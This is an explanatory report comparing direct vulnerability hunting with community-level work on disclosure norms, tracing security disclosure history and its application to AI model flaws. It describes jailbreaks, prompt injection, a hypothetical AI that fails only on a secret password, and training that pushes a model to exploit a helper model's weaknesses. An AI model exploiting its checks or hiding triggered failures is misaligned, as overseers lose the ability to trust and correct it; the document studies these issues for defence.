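# How AI safety efforts can engage the wider security research community

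## The two routes, and how to compare them

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Security research is the older profession of finding weaknesses in computer systems before attackers use them, and getting them fixed. The two now overlap because AI models run inside ordinary software, criminals try to misuse them, and the newest models can search other people's code for weaknesses with little human help. An organisation that cares about AI safety may therefore decide to spend money on security research, and it can do so by two routes.

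Direct search means paying people to look for flaws and report them. A team might spend a year trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards or reading the code of widely used software. The community route means paying for work that changes what the security profession studies, how it discloses flaws or which standards it writes. A team might spend the same year persuading AI companies to accept flaw reports from strangers, or drawing security researchers into multi-agent security, the study of threats that arise or grow when AI agents interact. Direct search produces a list of repaired flaws. The community route can produce a document that nobody follows, but if it goes well, it establishes a habit or rule that affects how people handle thousands of flaws the team never sees.

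Security researchers argued over a version of this choice long before AI was involved. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla found no clear evidence that finding and patching holes had made software better. He could not rule out from his data that people kept finding holes in a given program at the same rate for years. He added that the finders "could be doing other security work", and a mailing list poster, lists at notatla.org.uk (2004), asked what other work that would be. Answering that question requires some knowledge of what happens to a flaw after someone finds it.

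### From discovery to publication

In an invented example, a researcher feeds malformed pictures to an open-source image library and finds one that makes the library write past the end of its memory. An attacker who sent that picture to someone could run commands on that person's computer. This flaw is a vulnerability, which is a weakness in software that an attacker can use to break a security rule. The rule in this case is that opening a picture gives its sender no control over the computer. The person who discovers a vulnerability, here the researcher, is called the finder.

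She reports it first to the library's maintainers, who look after its code and are often volunteers. But a dozen companies use the library in their products, and each of these vendors needs to know too. Some of them run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. Such a programme also gives hackers permission to test, according to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023). This matters because researchers can face legal action for testing other people's systems. A vendor can offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith, whether or not it pays for reports. If contacting a dozen vendors is too much for her, she can turn to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between finders and affected vendors. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University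 has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

The next step is triage, which CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* splits into validation, where an analyst checks that the report is accurate, and prioritisation, where the vendor ranks it against everything else in the queue. Vendors rarely have time to handle every report as it arrives, and some reports are vague or describe problems the vendor already knows about. The maintainers then write and test a patch. For flaws in stable releases, Atefi and colleagues put the average time from first report to patch at 81 days for Chromium and 74 days for Firefox.

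Everyone who knows of the flaw agrees to keep it secret until the patch is ready, a period called the embargo. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with every extra party and every extension. Someone else may also find the flaw independently, which is called rediscovery. If attackers turn out to be using the flaw already, CERT/CC advises moving faster.

When the embargo ends, the vendors publish an advisory. The flaw gets a CVE, a public identifier that administrators anywhere can use to check whether their systems have it. This process, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline, is called coordinated disclosure. People have long disagreed about how long the deadline should be, and the shorter deadlines of November 2026 renewed the disagreement.

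After publication, hospitals, banks and people with old phones remain vulnerable until they install the patch, so CERT/CC lists deployment as the last phase, after public awareness. In the meantime, the advisory shows attackers where to look. A cloud company can avoid this by repairing its own servers before it tells anyone. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied what happened when Anthropic gave a group of large firms early access to an AI model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. He cautions that the release of a vendor's fix does not show whether or when users installed it.

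### Where a flaw in a model differs

Now suppose the same researcher finds that an odd way of phrasing a request gets a chatbot, in three tries out of ten, to explain how to make a chemical weapon. Her phrasing is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak that works across many harmful requests is called universal. She has found a model flaw, which is a reproducible way in which an AI model behaves unsafely or against its developer's policy, whether or not any software is broken. She could try to take it through the same phases as the picture, but she would run into trouble at nearly every one.

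Triage is harder because users expect models to make mistakes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one message is nearly worthless, and even thousands of missed messages may only require more training data. A report is valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. There are also outputs that a developer cannot accept even once. Somebody has to decide what failure rate is too high, which was mostly not an issue with the malformed picture. Companies also update hosted models without telling users which version they are using, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce the problem after a repair.

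A developer can patch a model by retraining it, changing its architecture or narrowing its stated purpose, none of which resembles correcting a line of code. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that a fix may not exist, because attackers have dozens or even hundreds of methods for constructing a harmful input and researchers find it hard to tell whether a defence works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who have both reported jailbreaks to developers, disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They say that companies can usually implement a fix, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Google says that such fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". The two sides may mean different things by a fix, since a filter can stop a known jailbreak while the tendency behind it remains in the model,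 where another phrasing could trigger it.

A model flaw is also likely to affect several companies' models at once. The same is true of the image library, but there the cause is shared code and one can in principle list the products that contain it, whereas no such list exists of the models a jailbreak affects. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that companies do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so the finder has to notify every affected developer herself.

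Publishing is the most awkward step. The text of a jailbreak is the whole attack, and anyone with an account can paste it in. A software advisory helps the people who must install the patch, but users of a hosted chatbot have nothing to install, so publication mainly benefits other developers, researchers and governments. A disclosure deadline is meant to allow time for a fix, so it serves little purpose if no fix is coming. Bieringer and colleagues leave the right form of disclosure as an open question and suggest that organisations pool harmful inputs and share them in batches, which would give developers time to harden their systems between releases. The finder is also less protected than someone who reports a software flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that asking a model for forbidden outputs breaks its usage policy, and that safe harbors may not apply because security programmes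 often exclude jailbreaks.

### Two professions, two meanings of "flaw"

Some of this difficulty arises because AI safety and AI security developed separately. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by whether the harm is intended. It defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks and preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability, which means that secrets stay secret, data stay correct and the system keeps running.

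*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) illustrates the difference between safety and security with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number that anyone can compute from the text, and Bob computes it again to see whether the two match. This works well against noise but not against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which takes a secret key to produce. According to the paper, the safety measures in language models similarly reduce accidental harm but are not robust against adversaries.

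The line is less clear in practice. Many people use "AI safety" to cover deliberate misuse too. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them. This is plainly an attack, but it succeeds partly because the model trusts its input too readily, which Lin and colleagues class as a safety weakness.

The two professions also keep different records. Safety people start from who was harmed and how badly, while security people need to know what an attacker can do. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a camera system that fails to recognise people with certain facial features as human. An incident database would record the harm to those people. If a burglar can get the same result by painting his face, a defender also needs to know how easy the trick is, how many people know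 it and which other products contain the same component. The decision to publish depends on the answers. There is little reason to keep a trick from defenders once attackers know it, but if few people know it, keeping it secret until it is patched makes more sense. Bieringer and colleagues counted 29 fields in the OECD's common format for AI incidents and found none on attackers or their capabilities.

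Definitions of a flaw in an AI system differ. The CVE programme, as Cattell and colleagues quote it, recognises a vulnerability only where someone can exploit a weakness to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's self-harm does not obviously qualify. Cattell and colleagues therefore define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the design's stated intent and scope, but under that definition a company that promises little will have few flaws. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit" policy. Their wording is close to CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, and extends it beyond security to safety and other undesirable effects. Including implicit policies closes most of the loophole, but leads to arguments over what the implicit policy was.

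### An accounting of leverage

Leverage is the harm averted per unit of effort, compared with what would have happened anyway. The two formulas below are original to this report.

*Direct search:* flaws reported × share fixed × expected harm per flaw × chance that no other defender would soon have reported it.

The effect of the community route can be estimated as the number of flaws the rule covers, times the change in days each flaw is exposed, times the expected harm per day, times the share of the change due to the effort.

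Each product is an amount of harm averted. Dividing it by the cost gives the leverage, and if both teams have the same budget, the costs cancel. "Expected harm" already includes the chance that attackers find and use the flaw. The two harm terms should be consistent. For example, a flaw that does $500 of expected harm a day and would otherwise stay open for 200 days has an expected harm of $100,000.

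The numbers in this example are invented. A direct-search team reports 40 flaws in a year, and vendors fix 75% of them. Each fixed flaw would have done $100,000 of expected harm, and there is a 90% chance that no other defender would soon have reported it. The team therefore prevents $2.7 million of expected harm. A second team with the same budget campaigns for a rule that covers 5,000 flaws a year and shortens the exposure of each by 10 days. Each day of exposure does $500 of expected harm per flaw, and the team deserves 20% of the credit for the rule, so its share of the prevented harm is $5 million. The table shows the results when a few inputs change at a time.

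| Invented case | Direct search | Community route |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2.7 million | $5 million |
| Team deserves 5% of the credit for the rule | $2.7 million | $1.25 million |
| Vendors half-ignore the rule: 2 days saved | $2.7 million | $1 million |
| Finders pick worse flaws: $300,000 each | $8.1 million | $5 million |
| AI tools find 400 flaws, all else equal | $27 million | $5 million |
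| AI tools find 400 flaws, vendors fix 10%, and the chance that no other defender reports falls to 50% | $2 million | $5 million |

The last two rows have mattered most since AI models became good at this work. Ten times as many reports avert ten times as much harm if the maintainers can keep up and nobody else is running the same tool on the same code. If both conditions fail, the team averts less harm with 400 reports than it did with 40.

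The value of the community route is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how much of the credit belongs to the team. The vendors may have been about to adopt the rule anyway. One could reasonably defend any share from 2% to 50%, which gives a range from $0.5 million to $12.5 million, and the ranking in the starting case flips once the share drops below about 11%. A rule that lasts for five years counts five times, which raises the estimate, but if the profession would have adopted it two years later anyway, the team can claim only those two years. A deadline that speeds up patching may even do net harm if it publishes the details before slow users have installed the patch, because a day of exposure is worse once attackers know where to look.

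Rediscovery enters the first formula twice. A find is worth less if another defender would soon have reported the flaw, and more if an attacker would soon have found it, because that is the harm the report prevents. Atefi and colleagues make a report's value depend on this race between defenders and attackers, and they note that patching a flaw no attacker would have found is futile and possibly harmful, because the patch reveals it. The two chances tend to rise together, since a flaw that is easy for one side to find is usually easy for the other. If they are independent and both equal *p*, and a successful attack would do $1 million of damage, the report is worth $1 million × *p* × (1 − *p*). That is $47,500 at 5%, $250,000 at 50%, and $47,500 again at 95%, so the best flaws to report are of moderate difficulty. Measured rediscovery among browser bug hunters, at roughly 4% to 12%, is well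 below the 50% peak, but the data stop in 2022, and cheap AI search could raise both chances.

The formula also treats flaws as if each did its damage separately, but attackers have alternatives. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, held that every fix improves security if vulnerabilities are sparse, but that they seem to be plentiful. Dan Geer, a security expert quoted by the outlet OODA Loop, said that removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six but undetectable if there are six thousand. In code with many flaws, the expected harm per flaw should therefore be much lower than the damage a single attack can do, because an attacker who can no longer use one flaw will use another.

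Defenders have alternatives too, which strengthens the case for direct search. When the firms in Mosk's study began finding more of their own flaws, outside researchers moved to other vendors' code rather than leaving the market. If a funded team finds a flaw first, the person it beat may well find a different one, in which case the last factor in the formula understates the team's contribution.

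## How security researchers settled their disclosure rules, 1988 to 2021

On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. By the usual estimate, this worm disabled about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the network. Administrators at different universities separately worked out the same repairs and had trouble sharing them, partly because many had disconnected their machines from the network to stop the worm. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC).

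CERT/CC kept reports confidential and usually published an advisory only when a patch was ready. It had no power over vendors, so it relied on its neutrality. A vendor could talk to it without dealing with a rival, and a finder could report a flaw without facing the vendor's lawyers. CERT still plays this role, and its staff helped design the AI flaw-reporting form that Longpre and colleagues published in 2026. But neutrality did little to speed up the process, and finders complained that their reports disappeared for months while attackers traded the same flaws.

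In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted flaws in full, often with working attack code and sometimes with no warning to the vendor. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, said that administrators who knew about a vulnerable service could at least switch it off, and that vendors who ignored private letters would respond when their customers read the details. Opponents said that it armed people who could never have written an attack themselves, and some evidence supported them. Browne and colleagues, whose work Rescorla cites, found that break-ins were fairly rare when attackers had only a description of a flaw and rose sharply once attack tools became available.

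### The deadline as a compromise

In 2000 both camps published rules with time limits. A hacker who wrote as Rain Forest Puppy posted a policy that gave vendors five working days to answer a report before the finder could publish. In October CERT/CC announced that it would publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for hard cases. After two damaging worms in 2001, Scott Culp of Microsoft accused people who published attack code of "information anarchy". The next year Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal submitted a draft disclosure standard to the Internet Engineering Task Force, but withdrew it when participants objected that the body wrote technical protocols, not rules of conduct.

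People called the compromise "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. In the same month of 2010, Microsoft replaced the term with "coordinated" disclosure, and members of Google's security team, who thought vendors were using "responsible" to stall, proposed a 60-day limit for serious flaws.

The economic argument for a deadline is that a vendor pays for writing the patch, while its customers bear most of the cost of break-ins. Arora, Telang and Xu model this in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A planner, such as CERT/CC, chooses how long to keep the flaw secret, and the vendor then chooses when to release the patch. Without a deadline, the vendor patches later than would be best for everybody. The planner cannot order the vendor to hurry, but it can shorten the secret period, and the vendor then releases the patch earlier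 so that its customers are not exposed while the flaw is public and unpatched. Shortening the period works only if the vendor cares at least somewhat about its customers' losses. A longer period does not always produce a better patch.

When Rescorla wrote in 2004, it was unclear whether real vendors behave this way. He noted that people often justified disclosure by the embarrassment it caused, but that there was no good data for such an effect and some anecdotes suggested the opposite. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, supplied data on a narrower question, how quickly vendors released patches. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, and estimated the chance that a vendor would release a patch on a given day if it had not yet done so. Publishing a vulnerability multiplied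 that chance by nearly two and a half. For a vendor with a steady 1% chance a day, this would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Vendors also responded more slowly when the disclosure did not come from CERT/CC, so the coordinator's involvement seems to have had an effect beyond that of publicity alone.

However, the study was observational, since nobody assigned flaws at random to be published or kept secret. When the blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the study's raw data on how long flaws went unpatched, the curves went against the popular belief that publicity hurries vendors. This is probably because finders report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. Arora and colleagues adjusted for severity, which helps, but they could not adjust for whatever else a finder knew when deciding to publish. CERT/CC also often waited to publish until a patch was nearly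 ready, which would make publication look more effective than it was. On the other hand, the estimate doesn't count patches that vendors rushed out before the deadline because they feared publication, even though the deadline prompted them. The direction of the effect is believable, but any leverage calculation that uses the factor of two and a half should put a wide range around it.

### Whether finding flaws uses them up

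Faster patches are more valuable if each one leaves attackers with noticeably fewer vulnerabilities to find. Rescorla doubted that patches have this effect.

He begins with a researcher who has just found a flaw that nobody else knows about. If she reports it, the vendor publishes a patch and attackers break into machines whose owners are slow to install it. Call the cost of those break-ins *C*pub. If she says nothing, there is no cost unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case the attacker first exploits it in secret, at a cost of *C*priv, and the public round of break-ins follows once somebody notices. With *p* as the chance that an attacker finds it, reporting reduces the expected harm only if

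*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

If software contains almost endless flaws, *p* is close to zero for any one of them, and reporting does more harm than good. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) described this as plausible. It used a rule of thumb of about one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of finished commercial code, which gives thousands of bugs in a product with tens of millions of lines.

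To estimate the supply, Rescorla took 1,391 vulnerabilities from ICAT, a US government index, and measured the time from the release of the first affected version to publication. If people were using up the flaws in a program, they should have found fewer each quarter as it aged. He looked at Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 and found no significant fall in any of them. When he grouped the flaws by the year in which they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling everything, which he knew would exaggerate the decline, gave a curve on which half the flaws come to light in about 2.8 years. (His paper rounds this to two and a half years in one place and three and a half in another.)

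Rescorla saw no net benefit even on that favourable curve. If attackers would eventually find the flaw, not reporting it only delays the harm, but delayed harm counts for less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the delay reduces the harm to 89% of its full value, so an attacker's discovery would have to be 12% more harmful than a researcher's to justify reporting now. At a rate of 12%, it would have to be 52% more harmful. Rescorla thought even the lower figure unlikely, partly because he had seen an estimate that attackers' secrets leak in about a month.

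In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tried to answer him with cleaner data. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for hunting their own bugs, and searched its source history by hand for when each of 140 vulnerabilities entered the code and when it was fixed. They then looked only at the 87 already present in version 2.3, released in May 1998. Developers fixed 58 of these in the periods following the first eight releases and 29 in the periods following the next seven. Releases came about every six months, so the rate fell by nearly half, and Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence of a decline. The decline was still slow, and the vulnerabilities had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

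The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. Rescorla could not find a decline in noisy data from many products, and Ozment and Schechter found a slow one in a single, unusually careful project. Neither study could measure how hard people were looking. If bug hunters had lost interest in OpenBSD around 2002, reports would have fallen even if the number of remaining flaws had not changed. But counting flaws also misses some of the improvement in security, because OpenBSD added defences that made the remaining flaws less harmful.

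In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added 1,630 vulnerabilities from Firefox. They found that both programs had become more secure with age, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Fixing vulnerabilities therefore seems to deplete the supply in old code that does not change. At least 61% of OpenBSD's lines had not changed in seven and a half years, so repairs there last. In a product that is mostly new code, researchers have to start looking for vulnerabilities again with every release.

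Rescorla's doubts were about routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw. He said that research into new classes of vulnerability, automatic ways of finding them, and defences against attack might well be worthwhile. Discovering a new class gives every vendor something to search for, so this work is closer to the community route than to direct search.

### How often two people find the same flaw

In April 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish company, Codenomicon, independently reported the flaw later called Heartbleed, which let strangers read the memory of secure web servers. The flaw had been in the code for two years, yet the two discoveries came within weeks of each other. Such coincidences are a concern for anyone who relies on Rescorla's low value for *p*. Shortly after Rescorla's paper appeared, Cramer (2004) argued on Bugtraq, in *Re: Paper announcement*, that discoveries cluster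 because people are drawn to similar places, so a flaw one person has just found is more likely than average to be found by someone else. Rescorla replied to a similar objection in June 2004, saying that independent rediscovery was an open question and needed more study.

Two groups measured how often outsiders find the same flaws in 2017 and got different answers. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation obtained records of just over 200 programs that attack zero-days, which are flaws the vendor does not know about, from a group that built the programs in secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they checked which of the flaws had since become public and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stock in a year. The average flaw survived 6.9 years after its discovery. Such long survival is hard to reconcile with the estimate that secrets leak in a month,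 although professionals who sell to discreet customers may leak less than ordinary criminals.

In *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used vendors' records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities to count how many had a second, independent finder. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. For both products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came in the first month after the original disclosure, which fits Cramer's suspicion of clustering.

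Much of the gap comes from the different kinds of flaws in each sample. People who build secret attack tools prefer flaws that they expect to last, so RAND's sample tends towards obscure ones. Bounty hunters on Chrome or Android search the same program with similar tools and report whatever they find. The period also matters, because RAND's 5.7% covers one year, and the figure reaches about 40% over all 14 years of its data.

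RAND also could not detect when another secret group rediscovered a flaw, and Herr, Schneier and Morris could not detect when an attacker found a flaw and told no vendor. So neither study measured the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, which is the quantity in Rescorla's formula. As a rough guide, the table uses each measured rate in place of that chance and shows how harmful secret exploitation would have to be, compared with the public break-ins that follow disclosure, for reporting to reduce harm.

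| Chance that an attacker finds it | Source of the rate | Secret attacks must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND, one year | 16.5 times the public ones |
| 12.7% | Herr, Schneier and Morris, whole sample | 6.9 times |
| 21.9% | Herr, Schneier and Morris, Android | 3.6 times |
| 40% | RAND, 14 years | 1.5 times |

At the low rates, reporting looks bad unless secret attacks do enormous damage. But the comparison depends heavily on how many people patch. Rescorla noted that wider use of automatic patching would lower *C*pub and make disclosure more attractive, and browsers and phones have since adopted it. If most machines install the fix within days, even modest secret exploitation can do several times as much damage as the public round.

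All these rates describe people working by hand or with conventional tools, without AI. If thousands of people use the same model to search the same code, the rediscovery rate might rise well above the Android figure.

### Money, and protection from lawsuits

Netscape offered rewards for bugs in its browser in 1995, and Mozilla began paying $500 for serious ones in 2004. Most vendors still paid nothing. In 2009 three well-known researchers, Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov, announced at a conference that they would give vendors "no more free bugs". They could refuse because private brokers and governments were already buying bugs. Google started paying for Chrome bugs in January 2010, Mozilla raised its reward to $3,000 that July, and Microsoft, which had long refused to pay, started in 2013.

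Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner examined the costs and results of the Chrome and Firefox bounty programmes in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013). Over about three years, Google had paid roughly $580,000 for 501 Chrome bounties, and Mozilla roughly $570,000 for 190 Firefox bounties. Each programme accounted for about a quarter of the vulnerabilities that its vendor patched in released versions. The Chrome programme cost $485 a day and the Firefox programme $658, compared with about $500 a day for one developer on a browser security team.

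Google got over two and a half times as many flaws as Mozilla for nearly the same money. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000, while Google paid many small rewards and a few very large ones, which Finifter and colleagues suggested attracted people much as a lottery does. That is plausible, but with only two programmes, the difference could equally come from Chrome's popularity or the number of easy flaws in each browser. The comparison with a salary is correct as accounting, but it does not show how many of the hunters would have reported their finds for nothing, as many had done before 2010, or how many flaws an extra employee would have prevented from entering the code. The payouts also exclude the cost of the staff a vendor needs to read the reports.

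Bounties did less for researchers who feared a lawsuit. At the Black Hat conference in 2005, Michael Lynn described a way to take over Cisco routers. Cisco had sent staff to tear his slides out of the printed proceedings, and after the talk it went to court to stop him from repeating it. A bounty programme gave researchers permission to test only that vendor's products. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress made a broader change, exempting good-faith research on consumer devices from a copyright rule against breaking digital locks. In 2020 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies and to promise not to take legal action against people who followed them.

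ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, was published in 2014, twelve years after Christey and Wysopal's failed draft. It describes how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories, but it sets no deadline in days and carries no penalty for companies that ignore it. Its influence came through other rules that cited it. The US Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 directed officials to align their disclosure guidelines with the standard and its companion on handling reports, and federal agencies buy a great many devices. The long delay before Congress cited the standard limits how much credit its editors can take, as does the fact that many large vendors had voluntarily adopted similar practices in the meantime.

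### Project Zero's deadline

Google announced Project Zero in July 2014, with plans for about ten full-time researchers who would look for flaws in any widely used software, including that of Google's competitors. The team gave each vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, twice CERT/CC's limit, and then published the details automatically. The policy stood out because the team regularly found serious flaws and kept to the deadline when a large company objected.

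In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before the scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that the decision felt less like principle than a "gotcha", and that customers might suffer for it. A month later Project Zero added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a patch on the way. It also reported that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 flaws within 90 days. Among the 73 flaws filed since October and already fixed, the figure was 95%. That second figure overstates the improvement because it leaves out flaws that were still unfixed. A flaw filed in December, for example, could be counted only if it was fixed by mid-February, less than 90 days later.

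Later figures are more persuasive. Project Zero said that in 2021 vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported to them, down from about 80 three years earlier. But there was no comparison group. Vendors also hired security staff and automated their releases in those years, and they may treat a report from Project Zero differently from one sent by a stranger. The figures show that large vendors can meet a 90-day deadline, but we can still only guess how much of the improvement the deadline caused.

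Project Zero's policy changes give some evidence about which incentives work. In 2020 it tried waiting the full 90 days before publishing even when a patch came early, hoping that vendors would patch sooner to give users time to install. It saw no significant change in how fast vendors developed patches. In April 2021 it adopted a "90+30" policy. A vendor that fixed a flaw within 90 days now got another 30 days before the technical details were published, but one that missed the deadline got no extra time. For flaws that attackers were already using, the first period was seven days. The new rule addressed vendors' complaints that details appeared before most users had patched, while keeping pressure on slow developers. Project Zero said it meant to shorten both periods gradually. It left them unchanged in July 2025, when it began a trial of announcing within a week that it had reported a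 flaw, and it revised the policy again in November 2026.

About ten people changed an industry norm in this way, but they had help that few small groups can expect. Google paid them and its lawyers backed them. Rivals could easily retaliate against Google's own products, so the team had to apply the same deadline to Google. The team also arrived after 14 years of argument about deadlines, so any estimate of its leverage should give it only part of the credit. Rain Forest Puppy had none of Google's backing in 2000 and still influenced the debate with a policy a few pages long, because finders could adopt it without any vendor's permission. A group that doesn't find serious flaws can also write such a policy, but it has to persuade the people who do find them to use it.

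## AI safety borrows ideas from security, 2017 to 2022

While Project Zero was holding vendors to its 90-day disclosure deadline, a small group of people worried about much more capable AI was also reading security research. They had few flaws to report, but they wanted to learn how anyone comes to trust a complicated system, and security researchers had spent decades watching trusted systems fail.

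### The security mindset

The best-known result of this interest is *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He took the phrase "security mindset" from Schneier, who had observed that good security people can't enter a shop without noticing how they might shoplift.

Yudkowsky considers a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, and so can receive about 10^2,400 different inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, random inputs arriving at a billion a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but somebody who understands the program may be able to construct one. Years of trouble-free ordinary use are therefore poor evidence that a program will survive an attack.

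He then divides the mindset into two skills. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer who fears that someone will steal the password file hides it, then encrypts it, then hides the key somewhere else, but is still assuming that nobody can reach both the file and the key. The deeper skill is to remove the need for that assumption. The programmer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that can confirm a correct password but is impractical to reverse, so the system holds up fairly well even if someone reads the file.

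Yudkowsky applied this to an AI that improves itself overnight. Someone had told him that it probably wouldn't improve very fast. He replied that the design shouldn't depend on that guess. He said the system should measure its own improvement and, if it passes a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked it.

This is sound advice, but the password example works because somebody had already invented hashing. The essay offers no equivalent for the inside of a neural network, and its security expert admits that she doesn't know how to teach the deeper skill. In *Security Mindset*, a software engineer with over 20 years' experience also reports that the mindset was hard to cultivate in most colleagues, though having one or two "champions" greatly improved a team's chances. If that is typical, an AI safety group would do better to hire a few security people than to send everyone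 on a course.

Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, discusses systems so new that their builders have no best practices to look up. In the comments, a former consultant who had seen dysfunctional fraud prevention at large, successful companies objected that those companies may not be making a mistake. They lose a tolerable sum to fraud each year rather than pay for the elaborate precautions their experts want. That is reasonable when losses are small and frequent enough to learn from. Yudkowsky had in mind a loss that nobody recovers from, so the disagreement is largely about whether AI failures will start small.

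### Attackers, and systems that err

In *Control and security*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano claimed that securing an AI and keeping it under human control involve basically the same problems. He also claimed that the technical difficulties will probably appear first as security problems, because adversaries will look for situations in which a system fails. If he is right, ordinary security research also advances AI safety, and security researchers can help without first accepting any exotic predictions.

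Commenters found some gaps. Wei Dai knew of two ways to secure a computer system: proving it secure, or finding its vulnerabilities before the adversary does. He thought the second was hopeless against an adversary even slightly smarter than the defenders. Christiano hoped to handle adversaries no smarter than the best AI that available computing power could produce, mainly through adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it fail). He said he had nothing close to a solution. Another commenter imagined an AI that fails only when its input contains a certain password. Outside attackers would struggle to find the password, so attacks would not be the first sign of the problem.

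The security analogy is weakest for plain mistakes, because no attacker is studying the defence and changing tactics to cause them. If a car misreads one road sign in a million, engineers can measure the error rate, add a second sensor and accept the remaining errors. Treating each such error as a security hole would waste a lot of effort.

Training a model falls somewhere in between. It involves no intent to defeat anyone, but it favours whatever earns a high score, including tricks the designers never thought of. Yudkowsky anticipated this when he wrote that the optimisation matters more than the adversary. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives a practical case. Most schemes for making AI safe rely on a helper model to train or check the main one. If the helper has exploitable weaknesses, training can push the main model towards exploiting them, even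 though nobody intended an attack. The essay also notes that researchers have studied robustness to such attacks extensively but made only modest progress, which is a reason to doubt that more of the same research would help much.

*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* also quotes the safety rule of never facing a superhuman adversary, which has no strong counterpart in computer security. An AI developer can, at least in principle, decline to build a system it would have to defend against, whereas a bank cannot choose who attacks it.

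### What the 2018 and 2020 reports asked for

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage and colleagues asked AI researchers to explore, and perhaps adopt, several security practices. These included red teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and responsible disclosure of flaws in AI. They also questioned the field's habit of publishing everything. They suggested that, in areas of special concern, researchers could assess the risks before publication, share results only with selected groups, or keep a model on central servers and license access to it.

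*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), on which Brundage also worked, was more specific. It proposed a community of professional red teamers from different organisations who would publish best practices, study cases together and warn the wider field about common attacks. It also proposed that developers try bias and safety bounties. Existing bug bounties paid for security holes, so someone who showed that a system treated one group worse than another usually couldn't claim one. To pay for such reports, a developer would have to decide how to grade their severity, how much to pay and when to publish.

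AI developers adopted red teaming, but mostly without the disclosure practices that accompany it in security. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Anthropic researchers, said that most organisations have strong reasons not to share their red teams' findings, and that the field had no shared norms for releasing them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) still found less commitment to coordination in AI red teaming than in security red teaming. Developers also had commercial reasons to test their models, so the two reports only partly explain why red teaming spread.

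### Withholding GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could extend a one-sentence prompt into a passable news story. It cited the risk of misuse and released only the smallest of four versions, less than a tenth the size of the largest, calling this an "experiment in responsible disclosure". It released the larger versions in May, August and November, and in the meantime let a few research groups study the withheld models.

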